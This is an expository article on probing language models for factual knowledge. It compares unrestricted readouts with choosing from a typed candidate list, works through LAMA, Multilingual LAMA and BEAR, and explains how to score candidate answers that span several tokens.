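# Extracting facts from language models by choosing among candidate answers

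## Facts as triples and the table a language model can be asked to fill

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and in the process it learns a good deal about the subjects of that writing. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that learns to complete this sentence with "Virginia Woolf" has learned something about books as well as grammar.

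In fact extraction, researchers query a trained model about many subjects, such as the capital, official language and currency of every country, and write the answers into a table. They do this partly to measure what the model has learned and partly because it might fill gaps in databases of facts. The answers depend on the model, the wording of the query and the readout, which is the rule that turns the model's scores into an answer. If the readout accepts any word, a query about a capital sometimes returns something that isn't a city. Restricting the readout to a list of cities can recover facts that an unrestricted readout misses.

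### Triples, Wikidata and the shape of a relation

A fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The order matters because swapping the subject and object requires a different relation to express the same fact, as in (Paris, capital of, France).

Researchers mostly check triples against Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Every entity there has a number beginning with Q and every relation a number beginning with P, so capital is P36, official language P37 and continent P30. An entity keeps the same number whichever of its names is used. In *KAMEL*, a test set of Wikidata facts, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) give the example of Q30, which is labelled "United States of America" and also "USA" and "the States". Each of those strings is a surface form of the entity. Wikidata is also missing facts. In *LM-KBC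 2025*, the overview of a yearly contest in building databases out of language models, Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025) call such resources inherently incomplete, and they cleaned their Wikidata sample by hand before scoring contestants against it.

Three countries and four relations give this grid:

| Country | Capital | Official language | Currency | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | French | euro | Europe |
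| Belgium | Brussels | Dutch, French, German | euro | Europe |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Swahili, English | Kenyan shilling | Africa |

A relation-object table is the same grid filled in by a readout from a model's answers, and checking it means comparing the two grids cell by cell.

The columns represent different types of relation. Capital is one-to-one, with a different value in every row and one value per cell, apart from exceptions like South Africa, which has three capitals. Continent is many-to-one, with one value per cell but the same few values repeated across rows. Official language is many-to-many, because French is an official language of several countries and Belgium has three.

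These shapes affect scoring. Someone who knows nothing can write "Africa" in every continent cell and be right for 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 28%, while writing "Paris" in every capital cell gives only one correct answer. Any accuracy figure should therefore be compared with the relation's base rate, which is the score a constant guess can reach.

The number of possible answers varies far more outside geography. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the distinct objects that Wikidata holds for each relation: 88 for the constellation a star belongs to, 783 for the original language of a film or programme, and about 1.7 million for "follows", which links an item to its predecessor in a series. The constellations are easy to list, but a list of the possible answers for "follows" would be nearly as long as the data.

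### Facts in the model and facts in the text

Language models also produce triples through information extraction, in which a model is given a document and turns its sentences into triples. This is easy to confuse with asking a model for facts it has stored. *Wikontic* (2025) uses a prompt that defines subject, relation and object and then asks for Wikidata-style triples from the supplied text. A 2026 shared task on Arabic text, described in KnowledgeGraphEval's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), scores systems on much the same work. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026), which concerns relations with several objects, treats extraction from documents as a separate branch of research from the use of knowledge stored in the model. That separation is right, because a model could do well on the Arabic task by reading the text, even if it had never seen the name of a country.

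Extraction from the model itself is closed-book. The prompt contains the subject and the relation but not the object, so the object has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. One can test whether an answer came from the parameters or from the prompt. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) starts from a pool of 155 statements, 30 of them about capitals and 20 about official languages, and makes false versions by swapping in another real object of the same relation, so that the false statement is no stranger than the true one. If the prompt claims that the capital of France is Rome, a model that answers "Rome" has copied from the prompt, while an answer of "Paris" came from somewhere else.

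### From a prompt to a score for every token

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, so the closed-book prompt "The capital of France is" typically becomes five tokens. Text in other languages tends to need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can read and write, and it usually has tens of thousands of entries or more.

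The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, using information from the other tokens in the prompt. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. "The capital of France is" has five tokens, so it produces five hidden states per layer, and the information needed for the answer moves between them.

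Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, traced some of this movement in four models by overwriting hidden states and observing how the output changed. In early layers, replacing the hidden state at the subject's token ("France") controlled the answer 90 to 100% of the time, so the information the model needs about the country is already available there. At the last token ("is"), the relation begins to determine the output first, and the particular country does so 10 to 16 tested layers later, or 31 to 44% of the network's depth.

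Only the last token's hidden state in the top layer decides what comes next. Call it h, after a final rescaling step that most models apply. The model holds one more matrix, the unembedding, with one vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and it multiplies the two:

logit(w) = u_w · h

The result is the logit of token w, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

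P(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ exp(logit(v)), summing over every token v in the vocabulary

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "a", then "Paris" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

An unrestricted readout treats the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary, or the string the model generates, as the answer. For France, that will almost certainly be "Paris". But the readout does not restrict answers to cities. The word "a" can also follow "The capital of France is", and for a country that the training text seldom mentions, a filler word like that may well score highest.

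### The LAMA probe

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach that later work largely follows. It measured how much relational knowledge a model holds after training, without further tuning, using a probe called LAMA ("language model analysis"). The largest part of LAMA covers 41 Wikidata relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Each relation has one handwritten sentence with slots for the subject and the object. Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank gives a prompt such as "The official language of Mauritius is ___". The model ranks the words in its vocabulary for the blank, and the fact counts as known if the correct object ranks first. Accuracy, or precision at 1, is the share of facts known, averaged over relations.

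The strongest of the six models was BERT-large, which Google had published the year before. Unlike a next-word predictor, BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. The last step is the same as above, except that it uses the hidden state at the blank.

Petroni and colleagues allowed only objects that are a single token. Generating an answer of several tokens requires a search procedure, with settings for how many partial answers to keep, how to correct for length and how to penalise repetition, and they worried that these settings would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure. Generating several tokens well was also an unsolved problem at the time for models like BERT. To compare models fairly, they also had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared, because a larger vocabulary makes it harder for the right token to rank first, and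 one model used about 800,000 tokens while BERT used 30,000. In a loose sense, then, LAMA was already a test of choosing from a list, although the list included months, verbs and pronouns as well as cities.

Kalo and Fichtel point out that both cuts made the test easier. A token in every model's vocabulary is a frequent word, so the geographic answers tend to be countries and large, famous cities rather than villages, which are not on the list.

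BERT-large scored 32.3% on the Wikidata relations. A conventional relation extractor scored 33.8%, although it received sentences expressing the facts and generous help matching names. Petroni and colleagues presented the closeness of these scores as their main finding, but the breakdown by shape is more informative. The "constant guess" column gives the score for always answering with the relation's most frequent object in the test data.

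| Shape of relation | Relations | Facts | Constant guess (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 |

On the one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", always guessing the same answer is almost never right, while BERT-large answers three in four correctly. That is good evidence that it holds those facts, though it comes from only two relations. On the many-to-many relations, BERT-large beats the constant guess by only about two points, which is very little evidence that it holds those facts. Later critics found that parts of the data could be guessed in other ways too.

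Petroni and colleagues print individual answers that show how the misses come about. BERT-large was only narrowly right about the official language of Mauritius, giving English, the reference answer, a probability of about 55% and French about 41%. Asked what an English bulldog is a subclass of, it ranked "dogs" first, but the reference was "dog". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it ranked "Labour" above "Labor", the spelling the party uses. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", its top five answers were Manila, Philippines, February, December and Argentina. The correct country came second to a city, and two months followed because "created in" can also introduce a date.

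Petroni and colleagues report that BERT-large generally returned an object of the right type even when it was wrong. For example, it named IBM instead of Oracle as the developer of the JDK, a Java programming kit. They also found the correct object among the top ten tokens in around 60% of cases and among the top hundred in 80%. Many correct answers therefore ranked a little below the top, but finding out how many a list of candidates would recover requires examining the tokens ranked above them.

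### A lower bound, and what came after

LAMA used one sentence per relation. Petroni and colleagues knew that another wording would sometimes do better, so they argued that their figures were a lower bound. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They collected alternative wordings from Wikipedia and from automatic paraphrase, then used separate training facts to pick the best one for each relation. BERT-large's score rose from 32.3% to 39.4% with no change to the model.

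*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained small models on the same new facts in the same declarative sentences. The models differed only in their earlier training, which had presented facts to one group only as statements and to the other in five different forms. When asked to complete a statement giving a new capital, the first group scored 98.3% and the second 99.9%. When the prompt was a list request for the capital, the first group fell to 0.2% and the second stayed at 97.0%. The results for currencies were similar. A model can evidently score near zero on a fact it has stored, so a failure under any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. A success doesn't prove knowledge either, since a lucky guess can raise the score.

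Current work has moved beyond LAMA. It uses generative models, which write their answers from left to right, and accepts names of any length. This change made the task much harder. Kalo and Fichtel's test covers 234 relations, with objects that average nearly five tokens, and the best model they tried scored 17.6% on it, against 52.9% on LAMA. (Both figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers returned.) This year's shared task at AKBC (2026), a workshop on automated knowledge base construction, asks for the complete set of objects for each subject, however many there are. For land borders, the correct answer is Haiti for the Dominican Republic and an empty set for Mauritius. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026), an entry in the task, used a 24-billion-parameter model with separate prompts for each relation and reached an F1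 of 0.62 overall, with 0.95 on land borders and 0.23 on stadium capacity.

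## Choosing from a list of candidates instead of the whole vocabulary

In the LAMA probe, BERT-large ranked some tokens highly that could not have been right for any subject, such as "February" for the country where a television show was created. One remedy keeps the same model and prompt and changes only how the answer is chosen from the scores.

### Two ways to read the same scores

Take a prompt t, such as "The capital of France is", and let P(w | t) be the probability that the model gives to token w as the next token (or, for BERT, as the filler of the blank). The unrestricted readout searches the whole vocabulary V:

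answer = argmax P(w | t), over every w in V

Argmax means the item with the highest value, as opposed to the value itself. The restricted readout needs one more ingredient, a candidate set C for the relation, and ignores every token outside it:

answer = argmax P(c | t), over every c in C

C might be a list of cities for the capital column and a list of currencies for the currency column. All the countries in a column share the same C. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) call the second rule typed querying in *Multilingual LAMA*, because the candidates have the type that the relation requires. Other researchers had used variants of it earlier.

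We assume for now that every candidate is a single token, so the model's output already contains a score for it. Names with several tokens need a rule for combining their scores into one, and that rule has its own problems.

People often want the candidates' probabilities to add up to one, so they renormalise:

P_C(c) = P(c | t) / Σ P(c' | t), summing over every c' in C

The denominator is the same positive number for every candidate, so the division can't change their order. If "Paris" was seven times as probable as "Lyon" before the division, it still is afterwards. The list therefore doesn't add any preference between cities that wasn't already in the model's scores. The unrestricted readout discards that preference when a token like "the" comes first.

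### Which cells of the table can change

Suppose that the right object o is in C, that both readouts use the same prompt, and that no two tokens tie.

If the unrestricted readout returns o, then o outscores every other token in the vocabulary, including the other candidates. The restricted readout therefore also returns o, so restriction never loses a fact that the unrestricted readout retrieves.

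The same reasoning covers some of the errors. If the unrestricted readout returns a wrong token that happens to be in C, the restricted readout returns that same wrong token. The two readouts can disagree only in cells where the free answer lies outside the list. In those cells, the restricted readout recovers the fact exactly when every token that outscores o is outside C:

accuracy with C = accuracy with V + share of facts where o is not first, but every token above it is outside C

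The gain from using a list can't exceed the share of cells whose free answer isn't on the list, which is easy to calculate. BERT-large usually named an object of the right type even when it was wrong, so a list can help only to a limited extent on its English prompts.

Choosing from a list of candidates would correct some of the wrong answers that Petroni and colleagues printed, but not others. For the show created in the Philippines, the only token ranked above "Philippines" was "Manila", so a list of countries recovers the fact. For the developer of the JDK, BERT-large answered IBM, which would be on any reasonable list of software developers, so the error remains. A list recovers the right object only if it excludes every token ranked above that object, so an object in 300th place can be recovered while one in second place is missed.

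The guarantee depends on o being in C. If it isn't, the restricted readout gets that cell wrong, even when the model's free answer is correct. For example, a list of capitals compiled before Myanmar moved its government to Naypyidaw would make Myanmar's cell impossible to get right.

Shortening a candidate list while keeping the right object on it can raise the score but never lower it, because the change only removes competing candidates. If C contains only the right answer, every model scores 100%. An accuracy figure from a restricted readout therefore means little unless the reader knows what was on the list.

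### The capital of Australia

The invented probabilities below are for two imaginary models completing the prompt "The capital of Australia is". Each name counts as one token.

| Next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| a | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Canberra | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Sydney | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Wellington | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All other national capitals together | 0.02 | 0.02 |
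| All remaining tokens together | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The unrestricted readout returns "the" for both models and misses the fact twice.

Now let C be the world's national capitals plus Sydney and Melbourne. Model A assigns these candidates a total probability of 0.26. After renormalising, Canberra has 54%, from a probability of 0.14, and Sydney has 23%. Model A already ranked Canberra above every other city, and the two tokens that outscored it are not in C, so the readout recovers the fact.

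In Model B, by contrast, the city candidates have a total probability of 0.38, of which Sydney has 47% and Canberra 32%, so the readout returns Sydney. This is still an error, but it is more useful than "the" because a high score for "Sydney" is evidence of a mistaken belief about Australia. A high score for "the" is not, since "The capital of Australia is the" could continue with "city of Canberra".

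Removing Sydney and Melbourne leaves only national capitals in C. Model B now returns Canberra with 80% (0.12 out of 0.15), and model A returns it with 82%. The two models look almost identical on this list, although model B gives Sydney one and a half times the probability of Canberra. The list hides this mistake, and renormalising makes model B's answer look confident.

The formula above treats "Sydney" and "the" the same way, as tokens outside C that outscore the right object. A gain from a narrow list therefore mixes facts that ranked below filler words with facts that ranked below wrong answers, and the difference matters for whether a recovered fact counts as knowledge. Using both lists separates the two groups and takes almost no extra compute, since one run of the model supplies the scores for both.

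### Where the candidates come from

Kassner and colleagues used the easiest source: for each relation, C is the set of all objects in the dataset's own facts for that relation. The right object is then always on the list, as the guarantee requires. But because the list comes from the answer key, it can change when someone adds facts, and it is only as clean as the data. The dataset's facts about capitals include Nice for the French department of Alpes-Maritimes and Madison for Wisconsin, so the list is not limited to national capitals. If the facts also cover the Australian states, the list includes Sydney again, as the capital of New South Wales. Some lists contain odder entries. For the English prompt "X has the position of ___", the model answered "God" 68 times under typed querying, so "God" must be one of the listed positions.

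A second source is an entity-typing system, a classifier that assigns types such as "city" to names. Kassner and colleagues mention this option but did not try it. The list wouldn't depend on the answer key, and it would contain Sydney and Lyon as well as the capitals. But it would lack any city the classifier failed to recognise, and the model couldn't get a cell right if the correct answer was missing from the list.

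The list of candidates can come from a knowledge graph such as Wikidata. A query can return every city in the graph, or every object recorded for the relation. Listing every recorded object is practical for constellations but not for a relation like "follows".

Some researchers edit the list by hand. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) did this for *BEAR*, a test of 7,731 facts in 60 relations. They used GPT-4 to flag objects of the wrong type, such as the job title "president" among named heads of government, and then decided case by case how to handle them. They dropped relations whose subjects or objects were too varied for a sensible prompt. Most of the remaining relations have between 5 and 25 candidates, and the one-to-one relations have up to 60.

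They also balanced the answers, so that each candidate within a relation is correct equally often. In LAMA's continent relation, by contrast, Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the facts, because the sample includes many tiny islands near the Antarctic coast. With balanced answers, always guessing the same candidate scores no better than guessing at random, which gets 4.7% over the whole test and 1.7% on the one-to-one relations.

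Wiland and colleagues illustrate their readout with the capital of Uganda. They insert each candidate into the sentence "The capital of Uganda is ___" and compare the log-probabilities the model gives the finished sentences. Kampala gets −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8. Differences in log-probability correspond to ratios of probabilities, so the Kampala sentence is e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as probable as the runner-up. The other three candidates are the capitals of Brunei, Bhutan and Argentina. The list leaves out Entebbe, the seat of Uganda's colonial government, so a model that confused the two Ugandan cities would still pass.

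Tests with shorter candidate lists don't always produce higher scores. BERT-large scored 19.9% on *BEAR*, which never offered more than 60 options, and 32.3% on LAMA, which used a much longer list. The two tests also differ in their facts, prompts and scoring, so these scores aren't directly comparable. When Wiland and colleagues applied their own scoring to the relations that both tests share, *BEAR*'s facts were still harder. They attribute this to *BEAR*'s balanced answers and to the removal of subjects whose names give away the answer, such as the Apple Watch, whose name reveals its maker. BERT-large's lead over the constant guess is nonetheless larger on *BEAR*, at about 15 points compared with 10 on LAMA.

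The last common source of candidates is a random sample of objects from the same relation, which reduces computation when the full list is long. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, ranked the right object against 50 such distractors, so a random guess succeeds about 2% of the time. The sample can also leave out strong rivals by chance. Suppose a relation has 500 wrong objects and three of them outscore the right one. The model fails on the full list. A random sample of 50 misses any given rival with probability 0.9, so it misses all three, and counts the fact as known, with probability of roughly 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Semenov and Sennrich consider 50 distractors enough for variety and call the best way to choose them an open question. This inflation matters less for comparing two prompts on the same sample,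 which was their purpose, than for estimating how many facts a model knows.

Petroni and colleagues had already excluded some candidates. When a subject had several valid objects, they removed the other valid ones before ranking the one being tested, so that Dutch could not rank above French as an official language of Belgium.

### The experiment in 53 languages

Multilingual LAMA remains the standard demonstration of the effect of choosing from a candidate list. It tested mBERT, a version of BERT that Google trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias. Kassner and colleagues translated LAMA's prompts with Google Translate and took translated entity names from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. Many entities had no name in the smaller languages, so the team kept only the 53 languages that retained more than a fifth of the facts. On average, these languages retained 43%.

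They then ran both readouts. On objects of more than one token, mean precision at 1 over the 53 languages was 0.03 without a list and 0.17 with one. The list also helped on single-token objects. The errors without a list were often answers of the wrong type. For "X was born in ___", the English-only BERT answered with cities, while mBERT answered with years, which fit the sentence but don't give a birthplace.

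Kassner and colleagues give two further reasons why free answering did badly. The first is that French has no single word for "in" before a country, and uses "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde". LAMA allows only one template per relation, so whichever preposition it contains will be ungrammatical with many of the right countries, which lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to geography. A list reduces this problem because a country competes only with other countries, though some of those will still fit the preposition better. The second reason is that the search is so large. BERT has 30,000 tokens, so two blanks already allow 900 million combinations, almost none of which are names.

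The jump from 0.03 to 0.17 therefore has several causes, and it isn't simply the share of facts whose correct answers had ranked below years and filler words. Kassner and colleagues also reported no constant-guess score for comparison, so some of the 0.17 may come from popular objects that the model would pick for almost any subject. The result does show that free answering on long names was a nearly useless measure of what mBERT had stored.

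A gap between the two readouts also appears in much larger models. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 from 32.3% to 46.0% by restricting its answers to unique surface forms (*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*). They link the gap more to competing spellings than to answers of the wrong type.

Typed querying did nothing about mBERT's preferences within the list. Kassner and colleagues counted the most frequent answers to "X was created in ___", using the same facts in four languages:

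| Language of the prompt | Most frequent answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| English | Japan (170) | Italy (56) |
| German | Germany (217) | Japan (70) |
| Italian | Italy (167) | Japan (92) |
| Dutch | Netherlands (172) | Italy (50) |

mBERT predicted "Italy" 167 times when the prompts were in Italian and 56 times when they asked about the same facts in English, so for at least 111 facts the answer changed to Italy with the language. Restricting the candidates to countries does not exclude any of these answers, as the derivation predicts, because Italy is a country. The effect of the prompt language varied by relation. For "X is a member of ___", the most frequent answer was FIFA in all four languages, while for "X has the position of ___" it was bishop in English, economist in German, pastor in Italian and mayor in Dutch.

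Asking in many languages and taking the majority answer did reduce the pull toward countries where the query language is spoken, because Italian's preference for Italy and Dutch's preference for the Netherlands each count as only one vote. This pooled method scored 41.1% on LAMA, compared with 35.0% for mBERT in English and 38.5% for the English-only BERT.

### Fixing the type through the prompt

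Kassner and colleagues tested whether better prompts could also produce answers of the right type. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated templates in German, Hindi and Japanese, then reworded some of them to draw out the right type of object. Under the unrestricted readout, the German score rose from 18.1% to 19.4% with the corrections and to 20.9% with the rewording. Hindi went from 5.4% to 6.2%, and Japanese from 0.4% to 0.7%. They concluded that changing templates doesn't solve the type problem.

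Examples in the prompt have a larger effect. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, asked BERT-large to complete "Rodmarton is a ___", where Rodmarton is an English village. Its top two answers were "farmer" and "businessman". When they put "Nantmor is a village." in front, the top answer became "village", at 75.5%. Much of that could be copying, since the example contains the answer. With an unrelated example about an airport, "town" came first at 16.9% and "village" second at 14.7%, which is better evidence that the model contained some information about what Rodmarton is.

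Ten examples about similar subjects raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.5% to 44.8% on LAMA's Wikidata facts. Unlike a candidate list, examples change the model's scores, so they can make it miss facts it previously got right. The same ten examples lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 68.7% on the one-to-one relations, and from 16.1% to 11.0% on a separate set of birthplaces.

The 2021 finding that better templates hardly matter does not hold for newer models. Semenov and Sennrich still had the model choose among candidate answers, but they used Llama-2-7B and compared Multilingual LAMA's filled-in templates with whole sentences translated by Google Translate. Unlike templates, whole-sentence translation can inflect names and verbs correctly. The share of facts whose right object ranked first rose from 51% to 59% in Russian, from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, but barely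 changed in Spanish and Croatian. Fluency isn't the only cause of the gains, because Google Translate sometimes added a clarification, such as that a title belongs to a film, which makes the question easier. Still, choosing from a list doesn't make up for a poor prompt. Wiland and colleagues found the same with the smaller BERT, whose accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the prompt used "governmental seat" instead of "capital".

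Semenov and Sennrich found that Llama-2-7B often chose the right capital city even when the Czech prompt used the wrong word for "capital". Multilingual LAMA's template used "kapitál", which means capital in the financial sense, instead of "hlavní město". With the wrong word, the model ranked the right city first for 52% of subjects, compared with 89% for the right phrase and about 2% for a random guess. In the other direction, from the city to the country, the wrong word gave 79% and the right one 83%. When the list contains only capitals, the model can do well by picking the one it associates most strongly with the place. It is also possible that a model trained overwhelmingly on English text took "kapitál" for "capital" and understood the question anyway. Scoring a prompt with no relation word against the same lists would help to tell these two explanations apart.

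## Scoring candidate answers that are several tokens long

Choosing from a list is simple when every candidate is one token, but most lists of names include some that are longer. Wiland and colleagues found that one version of BERT splits 32% of 194 country names into several tokens ("Togo" becomes "To" and "go"). RoBERTa, a later model that also fills in blanks, splits 88%. Limiting a test to objects that are single tokens in RoBERTa's smaller version would remove 90% of LAMA's facts about capitals. Typed querying therefore needs a rule for combining the scores of a name's tokens into one score.

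### Adding or averaging

A generative model predicts a name one token at a time, each from the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a candidate a with n tokens after a prompt t:

sum(a) = log P(a | t) = Σ log P(a_i | t, a_1, …, a_(i−1)), for i from 1 to n

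No probability is above 1, so no logarithm here is above 0, and every extra token lowers the sum or at best leaves it unchanged. Short names therefore have an advantage. The usual correction divides by the number of tokens:

mean(a) = sum(a) / n

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's answers, uses the exponential of the mean token log-probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the candidates.

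The two rules can disagree even on an easy question. Wiland and colleagues' scores for the capital of Uganda were sums over whole sentences. To convert them to means, we can assume that the model splits "Kampala" into one token, "Thimphu" and "Buenos Aires" into two each, and "Bandar Seri Begawan" into four, and that the rest of the sentence, including the full stop, takes six tokens.

| Candidate | Tokens in the sentence | Sum | Mean per token |
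|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | 7 | −6.2 | −0.89 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | 10 | −7.1 | −0.71 |
| Thimphu | 8 | −8.4 | −1.05 |
| Buenos Aires | 8 | −9.8 | −1.23 |

Summing the token scores selects Kampala, while averaging them selects Bandar Seri Begawan. The ranking would reverse even if the longer name were only three tokens long, one for each word.

The mean favors long names whose later parts are easy to predict. Very little text contains "Bandar Seri" without "Begawan" after it, so the third word has a log-probability close to zero given the first two. Adding it hardly changes the sum but raises the mean. Wiland and colleagues give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". The last piece is almost certain after the first two, so the average for "souvenir" can be higher than the score of the single token "gift" even when "gift" is the more likely word. Averaging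 over the whole sentence adds to the effect, because "The capital of Uganda is" contributes the same negative log-probability for every candidate, and a long name spreads it over more tokens.

On their own test, the mean tended to give lower accuracy than the sum, and they recommend the sum for both types of model. A grammar experiment in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) shows the same overcorrection with two-token singular verbs and one-token plural verbs. After the early stages of training, the singular's mean score was always higher than the plural's score, so the mean cannot be used to test whether a model matches the verb to its subject.

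Neither rule is always best. Another option is to divide the sum by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how a model splits the name into tokens. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), dividing by characters often did better than dividing by tokens on two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, but dividing by tokens often did better for models trained to answer with a label. These results may not apply to capitals, because the answers in such tests are phrases, whose later words are harder to guess than the end of a city's name.

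The evaluation set-up, including the scoring rule, can change how models rank. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two reasonable set-ups. The second ranking largely reversed the first, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The set-ups differed in five ways, including length correction, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from length correction. The result is still a good reason to publish the scoring rule along with the score.

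### A substitute for models that fill in blanks

BERT and RoBERTa have no left-to-right probabilities to add up. The standard substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) developed into a general way of ranking sentences. It hides each token of a sentence S in turn, asks the model for the probability of the hidden token given all the others, and adds the logarithms:

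PLL(S) = Σ log P(s_i | every other token of S), for i from 1 to the number of tokens

The result isn't the logarithm of a real probability, because each token helps to predict the others and so gets counted as evidence many times. It also inflates the scores of words that are several tokens long. The model can easily predict "so" when "uven" and "ir" come right after it, even if "souvenir" is a strange word for that sentence.

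Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, fixed this by also hiding the rest of the word:

PLL_word(S) = Σ log P(s_i | S without s_i and without the later tokens of the same word)

Under the original rule, longer sentences in their main test set came out as more likely than shorter ones, although the reverse is expected. The new rule corrected this, and its scores agreed much better with those of GPT-2, a generative model. On BLiMP, a large test of English grammar, the new rule raised four models' scores by a modest 0.2 to 1.3 points. Wiland and colleagues used the new rule to test factual knowledge, but found no significant difference from the old one when they summed the token scores.

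The correction works only within words, so the scores of names that span several words should still be somewhat inflated. When a model predicts "Bandar" in "Bandar Seri Begawan", for example, "Seri Begawan" is still in its input. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) ignores word boundaries and hides a fixed number of neighbouring tokens, either one or six, whichever scores better on each task. The stated reason is that hiding a single token could make the score of a multi-token word too low, but Kauf and Ivanova measured the opposite effect.

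### The first-token shortcut

The method that takes the least computation scores only the first token of each name. One run of the model on "The capital of Uganda is" scores every possible first token, and the method returns the candidate whose first token scores highest. This works well enough when the candidates all have different first tokens and few other names share them. Even then, if the question is about India, the score for "New" in "New Delhi" also includes the probability of "New York" and any other continuation that begins with "New".

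Scoring only the first token fails when candidates share it. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, while studying how to read facts from hidden states. They asked OLMo-3-7B, an open generative model, which university each of 91 people had attended. The model's top next token was "University" for 54 of them. Of the 69 different universities in the data, 29 have names beginning with that word, and a first-token score can't tell those 29 apart. The usual scoring compares only first tokens, so it counts "University" as correct for anyone who attended one of them, even if the model would have gone on to name the wrong one.

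Answers other than universities share first tokens too. Rohweder and colleagues counted how many distinct objects in each of 47 relations share a first token with another object. The share was above 25% in six relations and reached 61% for people's mothers and 58% for their fathers, presumably because many parents have common first names.

Tokenization can cause stranger errors. Two relations in the study by Rohweder and colleagues cover the years in which presidents were born or elected, and the model's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". Both relations scored 1.000 on faithfulness, which is how often a simplified readout agrees with the model's own answer, because the readout and the model had both answered with a space. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. They also found that "Delhi" counts as a miss when the reference is "New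 Delhi", as does "Sao" for "São Paulo", but the letter "N" counts as a hit for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. They conclude that future tests should score complete objects.

### BEAR: one sentence for each candidate

*BEAR*, the 2024 test by Wiland and colleagues, scores complete names by comparing whole sentences, as in the Uganda example, so a list of 25 candidates gives 25 sentences for each subject. For a generative model, each sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For a model that fills in blanks, it is Kauf and Ivanova's pseudo-log-likelihood. The fact counts as known if the highest-scoring sentence contains the right object. Each relation has three templates, and the final BEAR score is the average over them.

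Scoring the whole sentence may seem wasteful, since only the name changes. For a generative model with the name at the end, it makes no difference to the order:

log P(a | t) = log P(t, a) − log P(t)

The last term is the same for every candidate. But when the candidate comes first, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the useful evidence is how well the rest of the sentence fits the name. For models that fill in blanks, scoring the whole sentence was clearly more accurate than scoring only the answer's tokens. This is probably because a correct "Kampala" makes a hidden "Uganda" easier to guess, which an answer-only score doesn't measure.

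Because every model can score a finished sentence in some way, Wiland and colleagues could put 16 generative models and 6 blank-filling ones in the same ranking. Some of the results:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | generative | 13 billion | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | generative | 7 billion | 62.4 |
| OPT-30B | generative | 30 billion | 47.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | generative | 1.6 billion | 26.2 |
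| RoBERTa-large | blank-filling | 355 million | 21.5 |
| BERT-large | blank-filling | 335 million | 19.9 |
| OPT-350M | generative | 350 million | 19.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | generative | 355 million | 19.0 |
| Random guess | | | 4.7 |

Larger models scored higher within every family, but Llama-2-7B beat a 2022 model with four times as many parameters. Wiland and colleagues also see a slight advantage for blank-filling models over left-to-right models of the same size. The evidence for this is thin, because BERT-large's lead over OPT-350M is within the variation between templates, RoBERTa-base ties with OPT-125M, and the two types of model are scored with different formulas.

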